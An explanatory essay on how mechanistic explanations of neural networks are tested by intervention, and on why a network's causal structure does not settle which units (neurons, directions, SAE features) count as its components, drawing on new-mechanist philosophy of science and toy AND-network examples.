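# Checking mechanistic explanations of neural networks against causal structure when the components are not given

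## What is being checked, and why the parts are in question

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that explains what a neural network does by describing the computation inside it. Such an explanation identifies some of the network's internal parts, what each one does, and how they turn an input into an output. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) contrasts this with behavioural study, which examines only the network's inputs and outputs.

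A mechanistic explanation of a neural network can match every output anyone has looked at and still misdescribe how the network produces them, so researchers test explanations by changing the named parts and observing what happens. But they first have to decide what the parts are, and there are many ways to divide up a network's arithmetic.

A *component* is a part of the network that plays a distinct role in producing the behaviour under study. A *candidate part* is a proposed component that tests have not yet supported. A *carving* is a division of the network into candidate parts.

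### Networks, causal models and interventions

A neural network contains two kinds of numbers, weights and activations. Training adjusts the *weights*, which then stay fixed. The network computes the *activations* for each input, one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's activations by weights, adds up the products, and often passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function such as the ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero. A *neuron*, or unit, is a single position in a layer that holds one activation.

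A very small network can illustrate most of what follows. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each either 0 or 1, and two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, which copy them. The output is h₁ + h₂ − 1.5, and a positive output means "yes". The output is positive only when both inputs are 1, so the network computes the logical operation AND. Every state of the hidden layer is a point on a plane, with h₁ along one axis and h₂ along the other. This plane is the network's *activation space*, and a *direction* in it corresponds to a weighted mixture of the two units.

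Most large language models are transformers. A transformer breaks text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a long list of numbers, called the *residual stream*, for each token's position. *Attention heads* carry information from one position to another. A head compares a "query" at the current position with a "key" at each position available to it, and copies over a "value" from wherever the two match. Blocks of neurons called MLPs work on each position separately. Heads and MLPs take their input from the residual stream and add their results back into it, so apart from some rescaling, the stream at any layer is the token's starting list plus everything the heads and MLPs have added so far.

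The small network is a *causal model* in the standard sense. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2023) defines a causal model as a set of variables, each with a function that computes its value from the others. An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value and recomputes everything downstream. On the input (0, 1), the small network outputs −0.5, a "no". Setting h₁ to 1 changes the output to 0.5, a "yes". Interpretability researchers mostly use two kinds of intervention. An *ablation* removes a part's contribution by setting its value to zero, to its average, or to a value from another input. An *interchange intervention*, also called activation patching, runs the network on one input (the base) but replaces a part's value with the value it takes on another input (the source).

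### Two explanations, and what each one commits its author to

A *circuit* is a subset of a network's parts and connections that is claimed to produce a given behaviour. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) gives an unusually clean example. A transformer trained on Python code has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In the earliest MLP, one neuron is active on any opening quote, and another is positive on a double quote and negative on a single one. Much later, an attention head uses the first neuron's signal as its key and the second's as its value. This lets it find the opening mark and copy its type to the current position, so that the model produces the matching mark. The whole circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

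Proposing this circuit means claiming that the listed parts are enough for the behaviour, that the network needs them, and that each does the job in its description. Gao and colleagues froze every node outside the circuit at its average activation, and the network still did the task. When they ablated the circuit and left the rest alone, performance collapsed. They checked the descriptions of single nodes by patching activations by hand. This is about as good as circuit evidence gets, but the network was built to be easy to interpret. Training forced most of its weights to zero, and the circuits for such tasks were about 16 times larger in an ordinary network of comparable quality.

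The other common kind of explanation concerns a feature from a *sparse autoencoder* (SAE). An SAE is a second network, trained on the activations of the one under study, that learns a large dictionary of directions and rewrites each activation vector as a sum of a few of them:

activation ≈ constant + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Each d is a direction in the dictionary, each f is how strongly that direction is active on the current input, and nearly all the f's are zero. A direction together with its strengths is an *SAE feature*. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on the middle of Claude 3 Sonnet's residual stream. The largest SAE had about 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. One of its features was active on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge.

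*Scaling Monosemanticity* makes two claims about its Golden Gate Bridge feature: that the bridge is reliably present in the text when the feature is active, and that changing the feature's strength changes the model's behavior in a relevant way. To test the first claim, another model graded roughly a thousand passages. The strongest activations all fitted the description, while weaker ones also included other bridges and tourist sights. Anthropic publicly demonstrated the second with *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of the model with the feature turned up, whose replies began to dwell on the bridge. Both claims could be true of a direction that the network never uses as a unit. The sparse autoencoder (SAE) that found the feature is trained to reconstruct activations accurately from a few active directions, and these may not be the network's components.

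### A fully known network with unknown parts

Neuroscientists and economists can measure the small-scale causes in their systems only roughly and can seldom manipulate them, but interpretability researchers can read every weight and activation in a network and set any of them to any value, exactly and as often as they like. As Geiger and colleagues point out, all the low-level causal facts about a network are, in an obvious sense, already known. Mueller, Brinkmann and colleagues (2024) add in *The Quest for the Right Mediator* that the computation graph can serve as the full causal graph from input to output. But that graph is far too large to understand, and the field has not settled whether neurons, heads, whole layers or directions are the right units for a smaller one.

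We still lack a description of the network in terms of parts that have recognisable functions. The two-unit network is a reason to doubt that the complete causal graph determines those parts.

Rotate the axes of its activation space by 45 degrees. The new hidden units are

g₁ = (h₁ + h₂)/√2 and g₂ = (h₂ − h₁)/√2.

The rotated network applies the rotation in the weights that lead into the hidden layer and undoes it in the weights that lead out. Since h₁ + h₂ equals √2·g₁, the output is √2·g₁ + 0·g₂ − 1.5.

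| x₁, x₂ | h₁, h₂ | g₁, g₂ | Output of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | −1.5 (no) |
| 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.71, −0.71 | −0.5 (no) |
| 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0.71, 0.71 | −0.5 (no) |
| 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1.41, 0 | 0.5 (yes) |

The two networks give the same output on every input, but their units compute different quantities. In the original, each unit holds one input, and the output depends on both. In the rotated version, g₁ holds the sum and g₂ holds a difference that doesn't affect the output, so ablating g₂ never changes the output.

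Suppose somebody proposes that the network stores the first input in one hidden unit, and tests this with an interchange intervention from the source (1, 0) into the base (0, 1). If the proposal is right, the network should then output "yes", as it would if both inputs were 1. Swapping h₁ produces this result. Swapping g₁ changes nothing, because g₁ is 0.71 on both inputs, and swapping g₂ changes only a value that doesn't affect the output. The proposal therefore passes on the unrotated network and fails on the rotated one. The rotated network still encodes the first input, but as the mixture (g₁ − g₂)/√2 rather than in a single unit.

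Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, use a similar AND network whose weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees. The network answers every input correctly but fails the interchange test on its neurons. For example, copying the first hidden unit's value from the source (1, 1) into the base (0, 1) gives an output of about −0.26, which means "no", when the algorithm requires "yes". Every such test succeeds once the hidden space is rotated back by 20 degrees. They call the earlier failure spurious because it resulted from an arbitrary choice of axes.

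The same trick works at realistic scale. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) replaced a transformer's normalisation step with one that rotations do not affect, then multiplied a random rotation into every matrix that reads from or writes to the residual stream. Prediction error changed by much less than it varies between training runs with different random seeds. However, in the trained models they studied, some coordinates of the stream reached extreme values far too often for the axes to be wholly arbitrary. They tentatively attribute this to the optimiser, the procedure that updates the weights, because it treats each weight separately. Transformers trained with scrambled axes performed just as well, so alignment with particular axes seems to be a by-product of training that the computation does not need.

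### Why neurons are doubtful parts

Rotating the hidden units can change what a network computes when a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, as it does inside an MLP. If a ReLU follows the hidden units of the rotated network, the −0.71 in the table becomes 0, and the activations are no longer a rotation of the original ones. The AND network still works because its output ignores g₂, but a network that used g₂ might not. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes such a layer as having a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are special and training has some reason to align meaningful quantities with them. It is therefore sensible to ask whether a neuron is a component, although it may not be one.

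Individual neurons often seem not to correspond to single concepts. Many are *polysemantic*, meaning they respond to several things with no evident connection. A single concept can also be spread over many neurons, as the first input was spread over g₁ and g₂. A leading explanation of both is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them directions that overlap slightly. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this by training a small network to represent five features in two dimensions. When each feature was rarely active, the five directions spread out into a pentagon, so no choice of two axes could give each feature its own axis. For large language models superposition is still a hypothesis, and Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

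According to the review *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025), larger architectural units are no better, because attention heads are also polysemantic and whole layers are too coarse.

But the case against neurons has recently weakened. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) looked for the circuit behind subject-verb agreement (choosing "is" or "are") in Llama 3.1 8B. About 200 MLP neurons were nearly sufficient. The behaviour survived when all the other neurons were set to their average values, and nearly disappeared when these 200 were set to theirs. Circuits made of SAE features were no smaller. Earlier comparisons had mostly measured neurons at the MLP's output, after a further multiplication by weights, where the axes have no special standing. Measuring just before that multiplication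 made the circuits about a hundred times smaller.

This is good evidence that neurons are a reasonable place to intervene. It is less clear whether each of the 200 does distinct work. They could be separate components, or they could each reflect parts of the same few directions, and counting neurons can't distinguish these cases.

### Three questions about a candidate part

It helps to separate three questions that a phrase like "this is the quote-detector neuron" runs together.

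- *Involvement*: does the candidate part make a causal difference to the behaviour?
- *Role*: does it do what the explanation says it does?
- *Parthood*: is it a component at all, or an arbitrary slice of the computation?

In the small network, g₂ is not involved. The unit g₁ is involved, but "g₁ stores the first input" gets its role wrong, because it stores the sum. The unit h₁ is involved and does store the first input. There are therefore two ways of dividing the network into parts that come with true descriptions. In one, the network keeps its inputs apart and combines them at the output. In the other, it adds them first and compares the total with a threshold. Ablations and swaps have settled involvement and role for both, but parthood is still open. Defining the parts as whatever units the network was built with would make them depend on which of two equivalent networks training happened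 to reach, since both sets of weights score the same on the training objective. Philosophers of science have developed stricter criteria for what makes something a part of a mechanism.

Published claims often go beyond their evidence at this point. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of a model that refuses harmful requests. If activations at some layer predict refusal, that shows only that refusal can be decoded there. If changing those activations changes how often the model refuses, that shows that intervening there has an effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that someone has found *the* refusal mechanism.

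### The order of work

Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into decomposing the network, describing what the pieces do, and testing the descriptions. Someone checking another person's explanation must first state the claim precisely enough to predict the results of interventions, including untried ones. The checker then lists the candidate parts and records where they came from, since neurons are built into the network but SAE features come from a second training process. Next, the checker intervenes to test whether the parts are involved, and then what role they play.

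A match at this stage may still be an artifact of the method. Joshi and colleagues cite work in which automatically written descriptions of features scored well even on random structure. So the checker also runs the procedure where there should be nothing to find, and looks for rival explanations that pass the same tests, including ones that divide the network into different parts.

When a test fails, the usual advice is to revise either the description or the decomposition, but the failure alone is not enough to tell which one is wrong. In the 20-degree network, the algorithm was right and the axes were wrong, so someone who assumed the neurons were the right components would have rejected a correct explanation.

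## What theories of mechanistic explanation require of a part

Biologists also explain what a system does by describing what its parts do. Since about 2000, a group of philosophers of science called the *new mechanists* has studied when such explanations are correct. They take many of their examples from neuroscience, where researchers damage, stimulate and record from parts of a brain much as interpretability researchers ablate, patch and read activations. Someone checking a circuit or a feature can use their criteria to separate parts that help produce a behaviour from parts that merely accompany it, but the criteria are less useful for deciding what the parts are.

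### Organised parts that produce a phenomenon

Machamer, Darden and Craver set out the best-known account of mechanistic explanation in 2000, and Millière and Buckner apply it to AI in *Interventionist Methods for Interpreting Deep Neural Networks*. A mechanistic explanation identifies a mechanism's parts, the causal interactions between them, and the organisation through which they jointly produce a phenomenon. Bechtel and Abrahamsen, who defend a similar account, describe this as explaining why by explaining how. An explanation must do more than redescribe the system. Millière and Buckner point out that writing out a language model as one mathematical function wouldn't explain why the model behaves as it does in a particular context.

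Craver, Glennan and Povich (2021), in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, illustrate the account with a roundworm that backs away when something touches its head. Sensory neurons turn the touch into an electrical signal, other neurons carry the signal to motor neurons, and muscles contract. These parts belong to the mechanism because they contribute to backing away. Every mechanism in the worm is a mechanism for something the worm does. Likewise, every circuit in a neural network is a circuit for some behaviour, so an attention head that helps to close strings in Python may be irrelevant to choosing between "is" and "are".

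A model can predict a phenomenon without describing its mechanism. Kaplan and Craver (2011), in *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, therefore hold that a model explains a phenomenon only if it maps onto the mechanism. Its variables must correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features, and the dependencies between its variables must correspond to causal relations between those things. Suppose someone claims that the two-unit AND network multiplies its inputs and outputs "yes" if the product is 1. This gives the right answer on all four inputs, but no unit or direction in the hidden layer holds the product. The claim therefore fails the mapping requirement, whereas the claim that the network adds its inputs and compares the total with 1.5 meets it.

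Ross, who disputes Kaplan and Craver's view that all explanation in neuroscience is mechanistic, reports that they also argued that a model explains more as it includes more relevant detail. Applying this claim to a neural network depends on which details count as relevant, since a complete list of the weights is as detailed as a model can get.

### Mutual manipulability

A part is *constitutively relevant* to a behaviour when its activity is part of what produces the behaviour, as opposed to a background condition or a side effect. In *Explaining the Brain* (2007), Craver proposed a way to establish this, called *mutual manipulability*. It has three clauses:

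- *Parthood*: the candidate is part of the system.
- *Bottom-up*: in the conditions relevant to the explanation, some change to what the part does changes what the system does.
- *Top-down*: in the same conditions, some change to what the system does changes what the part does.

The quotation-mark circuit that Gao and colleagues found includes a late attention head. The head is inside the transformer, so it seems trivial that it is a part. To test the bottom-up clause, the checker runs the model on code whose string opens with a single quote, but replaces the head's output with the output it gives when the same string opens with a double quote. If the model now closes the string with a double quote, changing the head's output has changed the behaviour. To test the top-down clause, the checker changes the opening quote in the input, confirms that the model's closing quote changes with it,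 and compares the head's output in the two runs. A difference there shows that the head's output changed when the behaviour was changed.

Both tests are needed because something can pass one and fail the other. Blood flow in the brain rises when people perform a cognitive task, but preventing the rise doesn't stop them performing it, so Craver concludes that the change in blood flow is not part of the mechanism. Someone completing a word from its first few letters needs a beating heart, but Craver counts the heartbeat as a background condition. The AND network has counterparts of both cases. In this table, g₁ and g₂ are directions in the network's hidden layer. The top-down test changes the input from (0, 1) to (1, 1), which changes the answer from "no" to "yes".

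| Candidate part | Can changing it change the answer? | Does it change in the top-down test? |
|---|---|---|
| h₁ | Yes | Yes, from 0 to 1 |
| g₁ | Yes | Yes, from 0.71 to 1.41 |
| g₂ | No | Yes, from 0.71 to 0 |
| The constant −1.5 | Yes | No |

The direction g₂ resembles blood flow, because it varies with the task but affects nothing. The constant resembles the heartbeat, because changing it to −0.5 would turn AND into OR, but no input alters it.

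Craver and colleagues say that a part is relevant if it passes both manipulation tests and irrelevant if it fails both, and that its status is open if it passes only one. Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, reply that Craver is less cautious in his own book, where he excludes blood flow solely because it fails the bottom-up test. This stricter practice seems right for a neural network, because a checker who can set g₂ to any value on any input, and never sees the answer change, has no reason to leave its status open.

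The top-down test is less informative for a transformer than for a brain. Editing one token can alter the activations at that position and at every later one, so many heads will change along with the behaviour. The test excludes constants and heads that the edit doesn't reach, but deciding which of the other parts belong to the mechanism depends mostly on the bottom-up test.

### The objection that wholes cannot be changed cleanly

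Baumgartner and Gebharter (2016), in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness*, argued that the top-down clause requires an impossible experiment. Craver had taken the concept of an *ideal intervention* from the philosopher James Woodward. An ideal intervention on X with respect to Y changes X and can affect Y only through X. Without this restriction, a change in Y might not be due to X.

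A whole cannot change unless at least one of its parts changes. Most mechanists also hold that a whole doesn't cause changes in its own parts, because a cause must be distinct from its effect. So anything that changes the whole must also change some part by a separate route, and cannot be an ideal intervention on the whole with respect to that part. Baumgartner and Gebharter give the example of the Mimosa plant, which folds its leaves when touched. The folding consists of certain cells releasing potassium ions, their pressure dropping and their tissue collapsing. A touch causes both the folding and the ion release, but it doesn't cause the ion release through the folding. Philosophers call an intervention *fat-handed* when it reaches its effect along more than one route.

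If mutual manipulability is necessary for relevance, as Baumgartner and Gebharter read Craver, then nothing is constitutively relevant to anything. One way to avoid this conclusion, which Bert Leuridan has defended, is to accept that parts and wholes cause each other. Another is to relax the definition of an intervention to allow for the overlap between whole and part. But Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the experiments are then no longer good evidence of constitutive relevance. The touch, the folding and the ion release would be correlated in the same way if the folding and the ion release were separate effects of the touch.

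How much this objection matters for a neural network depends on what the checker treats as the whole. The objection applies when the whole is a pattern of activations. By definition, increasing the activation along a direction in an MLP layer changes the neurons that the direction combines, so their change is not evidence that the direction controls them. The objection does not apply to editing a prompt, because tokens are not made of attention heads and the edit affects a head causally, through the earlier layers.

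### Causal betweenness

Craver, Glennan and Povich accept that nobody can intervene cleanly on a whole, and argue that experimenters never needed to. On their revised account a phenomenon is a process that runs from an input to an output, such as from the touch on the worm's head to its retreat. To be constitutively relevant is to lie causally between the two. Harinen (2014), in *Mutual Manipulability and Causal Inbetweenness*, had proposed a similar view. The revision replaces mutual manipulability with a set of *matched interlevel experiments*, which apply to the quotation-mark head as follows:

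- *Inhibition*: give the model a string that opens with a double quote, block the head, and check that the model no longer closes the string correctly.
- *Stimulation*: put the head into its double-quote state by patching, and check that the model produces a double quote.
- *Activation*: give the model the double quote without interfering, and check that the head enters that state as the model closes the string.
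- *Matching*: check that the head's activity in the inhibition and stimulation experiments is of the same kind, and in an overlapping range, as in the activation experiment.

The matching condition prevents a mistake that is easy to make in both fields. Suppose a touch makes one of the worm's neurons fire in oscillating bursts, and an experimenter makes the worm turn by making the same neuron fire steadily at 80 spikes a second. Both experiments "activate" the neuron, but they don't show that the bursts make the worm turn, because the two firing patterns are different. Extreme stimulation can also have effects that a touch on the head would not, such as killing the neuron.

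Steering experiments on language models run the same risk. If someone sets an SAE feature far above any level it reaches on ordinary text, the model's response shows the effect of that extreme setting and may reveal little about what the feature normally does. Setting a head's output to zero is also suspect if the output is never near zero in normal operation. An interchange intervention is better because the patched value comes from a real run, but the base input may never produce that value together with the rest of the network's state.

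Craver and colleagues present these experiments as sufficient but not necessary for relevance. Removing one kidney leaves the balance of the blood intact because the other compensates. Networks also contain backup parts, which make inhibition tests fail in the same way. A bicycle's bottom bracket, which holds the spindle between the pedals, is a different kind of exception. The bicycle needs it, but pedalling doesn't change it and nobody can drive the bicycle by stimulating it. The same is true of the constant −1.5 in the AND network.

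Baumgartner and Casini (2025, *Ergo*) object that the experiments are only sufficient for establishing relevance, so a failed experiment doesn't show that an explanation includes something irrelevant. They also object that the revision gives up on mutual dependence between part and whole. Tapping a worm changes the input to its behaviour, but changing the behaviour itself, meaning how the worm responds to taps, would require rewiring its nervous system. The counterpart for a language model would be retraining, which can change weights throughout the network and so is hardly a clean intervention on the behaviour.

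They also construct a case in which every experiment succeeds but the candidate carries nothing from input to output. In a transformer, the candidate could be a head whose output tracks the opening quotation mark only in long prompts, while the model uses that output only in short prompts and relies on a second head in long ones. Inhibition and stimulation succeed in short prompts, activation succeeds in long prompts, and the values match. But information about the opening mark does not reach the answer through the first head in any prompt.

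They recommend a standard test from the literature on causation. The checker keeps the context fixed, holds the other routes at the values they had before the change, then changes the input and sees whether the output still responds. Neural networks are well suited to this test. But the checker must already know the other routes, and therefore have a list of the other parts.

Even a successful test of betweenness shows only that a part is involved, not what role it plays. Millière and Buckner borrow three conditions from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding for a pattern of activation to represent something. The pattern must carry information about that thing, the model must use the information, and the pattern must be able to misrepresent the thing. The first condition alone is weak. If someone throws block letters into a pond, an observer with a good enough instrument could work out the word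 from the ripples, but the pond doesn't represent the word. Patching the quotation-mark head can produce a misrepresentation. The head then signals a double quote when the text contains a single one, and the model should make the corresponding mistake.

### Coupling that nobody can break

Baumgartner and Casini prefer a theory that they first proposed in 2017, which turns the fat-handedness objection into a criterion. If every known way of changing a phenomenon also changes some member of a set of parts, and nobody can find an exception, the best explanation is that the phenomenon consists of what those parts do. They call this the *No De-Coupling* theory. Something is a constituent if it belongs to a set of variables that meets four conditions:

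- *Parthood*: the activities in the set are parts of the phenomenon in space and time.
- *Coupling*: every cause of the phenomenon under consideration also causes a change in some member of the set.
- *Minimality*: no member can be dropped without losing the coupling.
- *No de-coupling*: the coupling survives when researchers take further causes into account.

Unlike the matched experiments, this gives a necessary and sufficient condition. It counts both kidneys as constituents, but not the bicycle's bracket. In biology, the last condition can only have inductive support, because someone may later find a cause that breaks the coupling, but in a small network algebra can show whether it holds.

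Here the phenomenon is the total in the AND network's hidden layer, h₁ + h₂, on which the answer depends. Flipping either input alone changes both the total and g₂, but flipping both together, from (0, 0) to (1, 1), takes the total from 0 to 2 and leaves g₂ at 0. So g₂ is not coupled to the total, and it fails the test on its own. The pair h₁ and h₂ passes, because the total cannot change unless one of them does, and neither can be dropped. The direction g₁ passes by itself, since the total is √2·g₁.

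The pair h₁ and g₂ also qualifies. The total equals 2h₁ + √2·g₂, so it cannot change unless h₁ or g₂ changes, and neither variable is sufficient alone. Paired with h₁, g₂ therefore counts as a constituent, even though the network's output does not depend on it. When a system's equations are known, unbreakable coupling means that the phenomenon is a function of the variables in the set and that none of them can be left out. The same quantity can be written as a function of many different sets of variables.

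A checker could avoid this result by not listing h₁ and g₂ together as parts, but the theory gives no reason to keep them off the same list. It deliberately uses a minimal notion of parthood, on which one thing is part of another if the region it occupies lies inside the region the other occupies. Every direction in the hidden layer is located wherever the layer is, so each direction counts as a part of the layer. Baumgartner and Casini acknowledge that writers on mechanisms assume that the notion of parthood is clear.

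The most useful of these criteria for a neural network is causal betweenness, tested with matched values in one fixed context. The coupling theory is also useful as a warning against mistaking an overlap between two descriptions for a causal relation.

### Whether any account supplies the parts

Mutual manipulability and the No De-Coupling theory both explicitly require a component to be part of the system. Craver, Glennan and Povich drop this condition, arguing that it adds nothing if "the system" just means everything involved in the phenomenon. But someone must still choose a candidate component before running their experiments. In the AND network, for example, lowering g₁ from 1.41 to 0.71 on the input (1, 1) changes the answer to "no", and raising it to 1.41 on (0, 1) changes the answer to "yes". Changing the input moves g₁ between the same two values. The unit h₁ passes the same experiments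 with the values 0 and 1. Both lie causally between input and output, but they are not separate components, because h₁ contributes to g₁.

Franklin-Hall argues in *New Mechanistic Explanation and the Need for Explanatory Constraints* that a mechanistic explanation must represent causes, describe the proper parts and choose the right level, and that even the most developed accounts don't constrain these choices enough to separate good explanations from bad ones. *Good Parts and the Explanatory Mosaic of Science* (2022) responds to the complaint that mechanists cannot exclude gerrymandered parts by proposing that good parts are those that figure in robust explanatory relations across the sciences. This is plausible for a nerve cell, which cell biologists and pharmacologists have their own reasons to recognise, but it helps less with a direction in activation space, which so far has few explanatory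 uses outside interpretability.

An older idea comes closer to deriving the parts from the system. The entry on mechanistic explanation in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science traces it to Herbert Simon, who described natural systems as *nearly decomposable*. On this view, a component is a cluster of things that interact more, or more strongly, with one another than with anything outside the cluster. A checker could look for such clusters without deciding beforehand what they are.

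But the checker still has to choose which things' interactions to measure. A crude way to apply the idea to the AND network is to count connections. With h₁ and h₂ there are four, forming two separate paths that meet only at the output. With g₁ and g₂ there are five, since each input feeds both directions and only g₁ feeds the output. That favours h₁ and h₂. But if the checker first discards g₂ because it has no effect, only three connections remain, and the count favours g₁. The wiring is therefore relevant, but which description it favours depends on whether the checker counts a direction that has no effect.

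### Organisation as well as parts

A list of the right parts can still leave out how the mechanism works. Dewey (2024), in *Anatomy's role in mechanistic explanations of organism behaviour*, observes that philosophers have said much more about which parts are relevant than about which relations between parts are relevant. Dewey uses the barn owl's ability to locate sounds in the dark to argue that the simplest view of these relations is inadequate. On that view, the relevant relations are just the causal links between relevant parts.

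A sound from 30 degrees to the owl's right reaches its left ear 66 microseconds after its right. Signals from the two ears then travel through a region of the brainstem from opposite sides, and cells there respond most when both signals arrive together. The right ear's signal starts earlier, so it travels further across the region before the two meet, and the place where they meet encodes the direction of the sound. This works only because the nerve fibres have matched lengths and run in opposite directions past cells in a particular order. A diagram of which cells affect which would omit the fibres' lengths and directions and the order of the cells.

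Transformers have no fibres whose length matters, so the lesson applies to them only in part. Their closest equivalents to anatomy are the order of the layers, the positions of the tokens, and where a signal enters a head. In Gao and colleagues' circuit, swapping the connections that supply the head's key and value would break the mechanism even though every part stayed in place. The connections are therefore as much a part of the claim as the nodes, and ablating nodes one at a time doesn't test the connections.

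Organisation also distinguishes a mechanism from an *aggregate*. In the encyclopedia's example, the grains in a sandpile are interchangeable, each adds its own weight, and their arrangement makes no difference to the total. The parts of a clock differ from the grains in all these respects. A checker could test whether the roughly 200 neurons that Arora and colleagues found for subject-verb agreement form an aggregate. If any neuron could replace any other, and removing each one weakened the behaviour by a fixed amount, they would be closer to an aggregate than a mechanism, and it would be misleading to assign each its own function.

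### Faithfulness at every step

Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, use ideas from this literature to define the field. They hold that a valid explanation in mechanistic interpretability is model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable. A *model-level* explanation concerns the network itself and excludes the surrounding software, such as the tools a chatbot can call. An *ontic* explanation refers to things that really exist in the network, not convenient fictions. A *causal-mechanistic* explanation goes from input to output step by step, without gaps, so a correlation or a statement of what a part is for doesn't qualify. An explanation is *falsifiable* if some possible result would count against it.

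They also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation has *behavioural faithfulness* if it produces the same outputs as the network. *Explanatory faithfulness* is stricter. If an explanation implies intermediate values sᵢ at each layer i, where the network's activations are xᵢ, it is faithful to the extent that sᵢ closely matches xᵢ at every layer, over a stated range of inputs. The claim that the AND network multiplies its inputs is behaviourally faithful, since multiplication gives the right output for all four inputs, but it isn't explanatorily faithful. A copy of the network would match perfectly at every layer, so the definition also needs their requirement that an explanation compress the computation into something people can understand.

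To apply the definition, a checker must decide which intermediate value to compare with which activation. The claim that the AND network adds its inputs implies a running total, which g₁ holds up to a change of scale. Neither hidden unit holds this total, so comparing it with each unit counts against the claim, while comparing it with the activation along the diagonal direction gives an exact match. The claim that the network keeps its inputs separate matches the units directly. Each explanation is therefore faithful if the checker adopts the parts that go with it.

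Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise part of this difficulty. They concede that there may be no clear test of whether a feature is real, and that anyone who trains an SAE is already committed to the theory that features are sparse and lie along directions. To defend the reality of features, they adapt the "no miracles" argument for scientific realism, according to which a theory's success in making new predictions would be miraculous if the theory weren't at least roughly true. This argument is a reasonable reply to someone who doubts that a network has any internal structure to find. But it doesn't help us choose between h₁ and g₁, because an explanation that uses either direction with its partner correctly predicts the result of every intervention on the hidden layer.

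## Why a network's causal structure does not pick out its own parts

The AND network can be described completely in terms of h₁ and h₂ or in terms of g₁ and g₂, and either description predicts the result of every intervention on the hidden layer. The same is true of other causal models, because anyone can rewrite a model in new variables without losing information. A complete record of what causes what inside a network is therefore compatible with many lists of parts, and choosing between them requires a further reason.

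### Two circuits for one task

A *translation* is a one-to-one redescription of a causal model's states in new variables. Replacing h₁ and h₂ with g₁ and g₂ is a translation, because anyone who knows g₁ and g₂ can work out h₁ and h₂. Replacing two numbers with their sum is not, because different pairs of numbers can have the same sum.

*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) works through a translation between two small circuits. Both circuits perform a task that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The participant sees two pairs of objects, such as two shapes and two faces, and should answer "yes" if the objects match in both pairs or in neither, and "no" if they match in only one.

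The first circuit has four inputs, A₁ to A₄, each 0 or 1. B₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, B₂ is 1 if A₃ and A₄ match, and the output C is 1 if B₁ equals B₂. In the second circuit, D₁ is 1 if A₁ and A₂ match, like B₁. But D₂ takes all four inputs and is 1 if B₁ and B₂ would be equal for those inputs, and C copies D₂.

| First pair, second pair | B₁, B₂ | D₁, D₂ | Output C |
|---|---|---|---|
| match, match | 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1 (yes) |
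| match, differ | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 (no) |
| differ, match | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0 (no) |
| differ, differ | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 1 (yes) |

No two rows have the same B values or the same D values, so the B values determine the D values and vice versa. B₁ equals D₁, and B₂ is 1 exactly when D₁ equals D₂.

Suppose both pairs match and an experimenter sets B₁ to 0 in the first circuit. B₂ stays at 1, and the answer changes from "yes" to "no". Setting D₁ to 0 in the second circuit doesn't change the answer, because C copies D₂, which is computed directly from the inputs. To reproduce the effect of setting B₁ to 0, the experimenter has to set D₁ to 0 and replace the function that computes D₂. The new function must ignore the first pair and give 1 when A₃ and A₄ differ and 0 when they match. Fixing D₂ at a single value wouldn't work, since the right value depends on the second pair.

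The second circuit's interventions also become complicated when expressed in the first circuit. Setting D₁ to 0 is a single change in the second circuit, but in the first it means setting B₁ to 0 and giving B₂ a new function of all four inputs, chosen so that the answer stays the same. Which interventions count as simple therefore depends on the variables someone has already chosen. The complicated versions are still legitimate interventions. Geiger and colleagues point out that they combine just as simple ones do, so an experimenter can intervene on one variable without disturbing the others, and can do two such interventions in either order.

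### What counts as changing one thing

B₁ and D₁ follow the same rule and have the same value on every input, but only B₁ affects the answer. This is because the experimenter holds B₂ fixed when changing B₁, and D₂ fixed when changing D₁. The same thing happens in the AND network on the input (0, 0), where the output is −1.5. Raising h₁ to 1 while holding h₂ fixed gives −0.5, a "no". Raising h₁ to 1 while holding g₂ fixed gives 0.5, a "yes", because g₂ is proportional to h₂ − h₁ and can stay at 0 only if h₂ rises too. The effect of h₁ therefore has no definite size until the other variables are specified.

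Spirtes (2007), in *Variable Definition and Causal Inference*, made this point with two particles on a line that don't affect each other. Their positions p₁ and p₂ describe them completely, but so do the mixtures u = 2p₁ + p₂ and v = p₁ + 2p₂. With the particles at 2 and 3, u is 7 and v is 8. Moving the first particle to 0 changes u to 3 and v to 6. Setting u to 4 while holding v at 8 moves both particles, to 0 and 4. Neither description is simpler, since in both, each variable keeps its value until something changes it.

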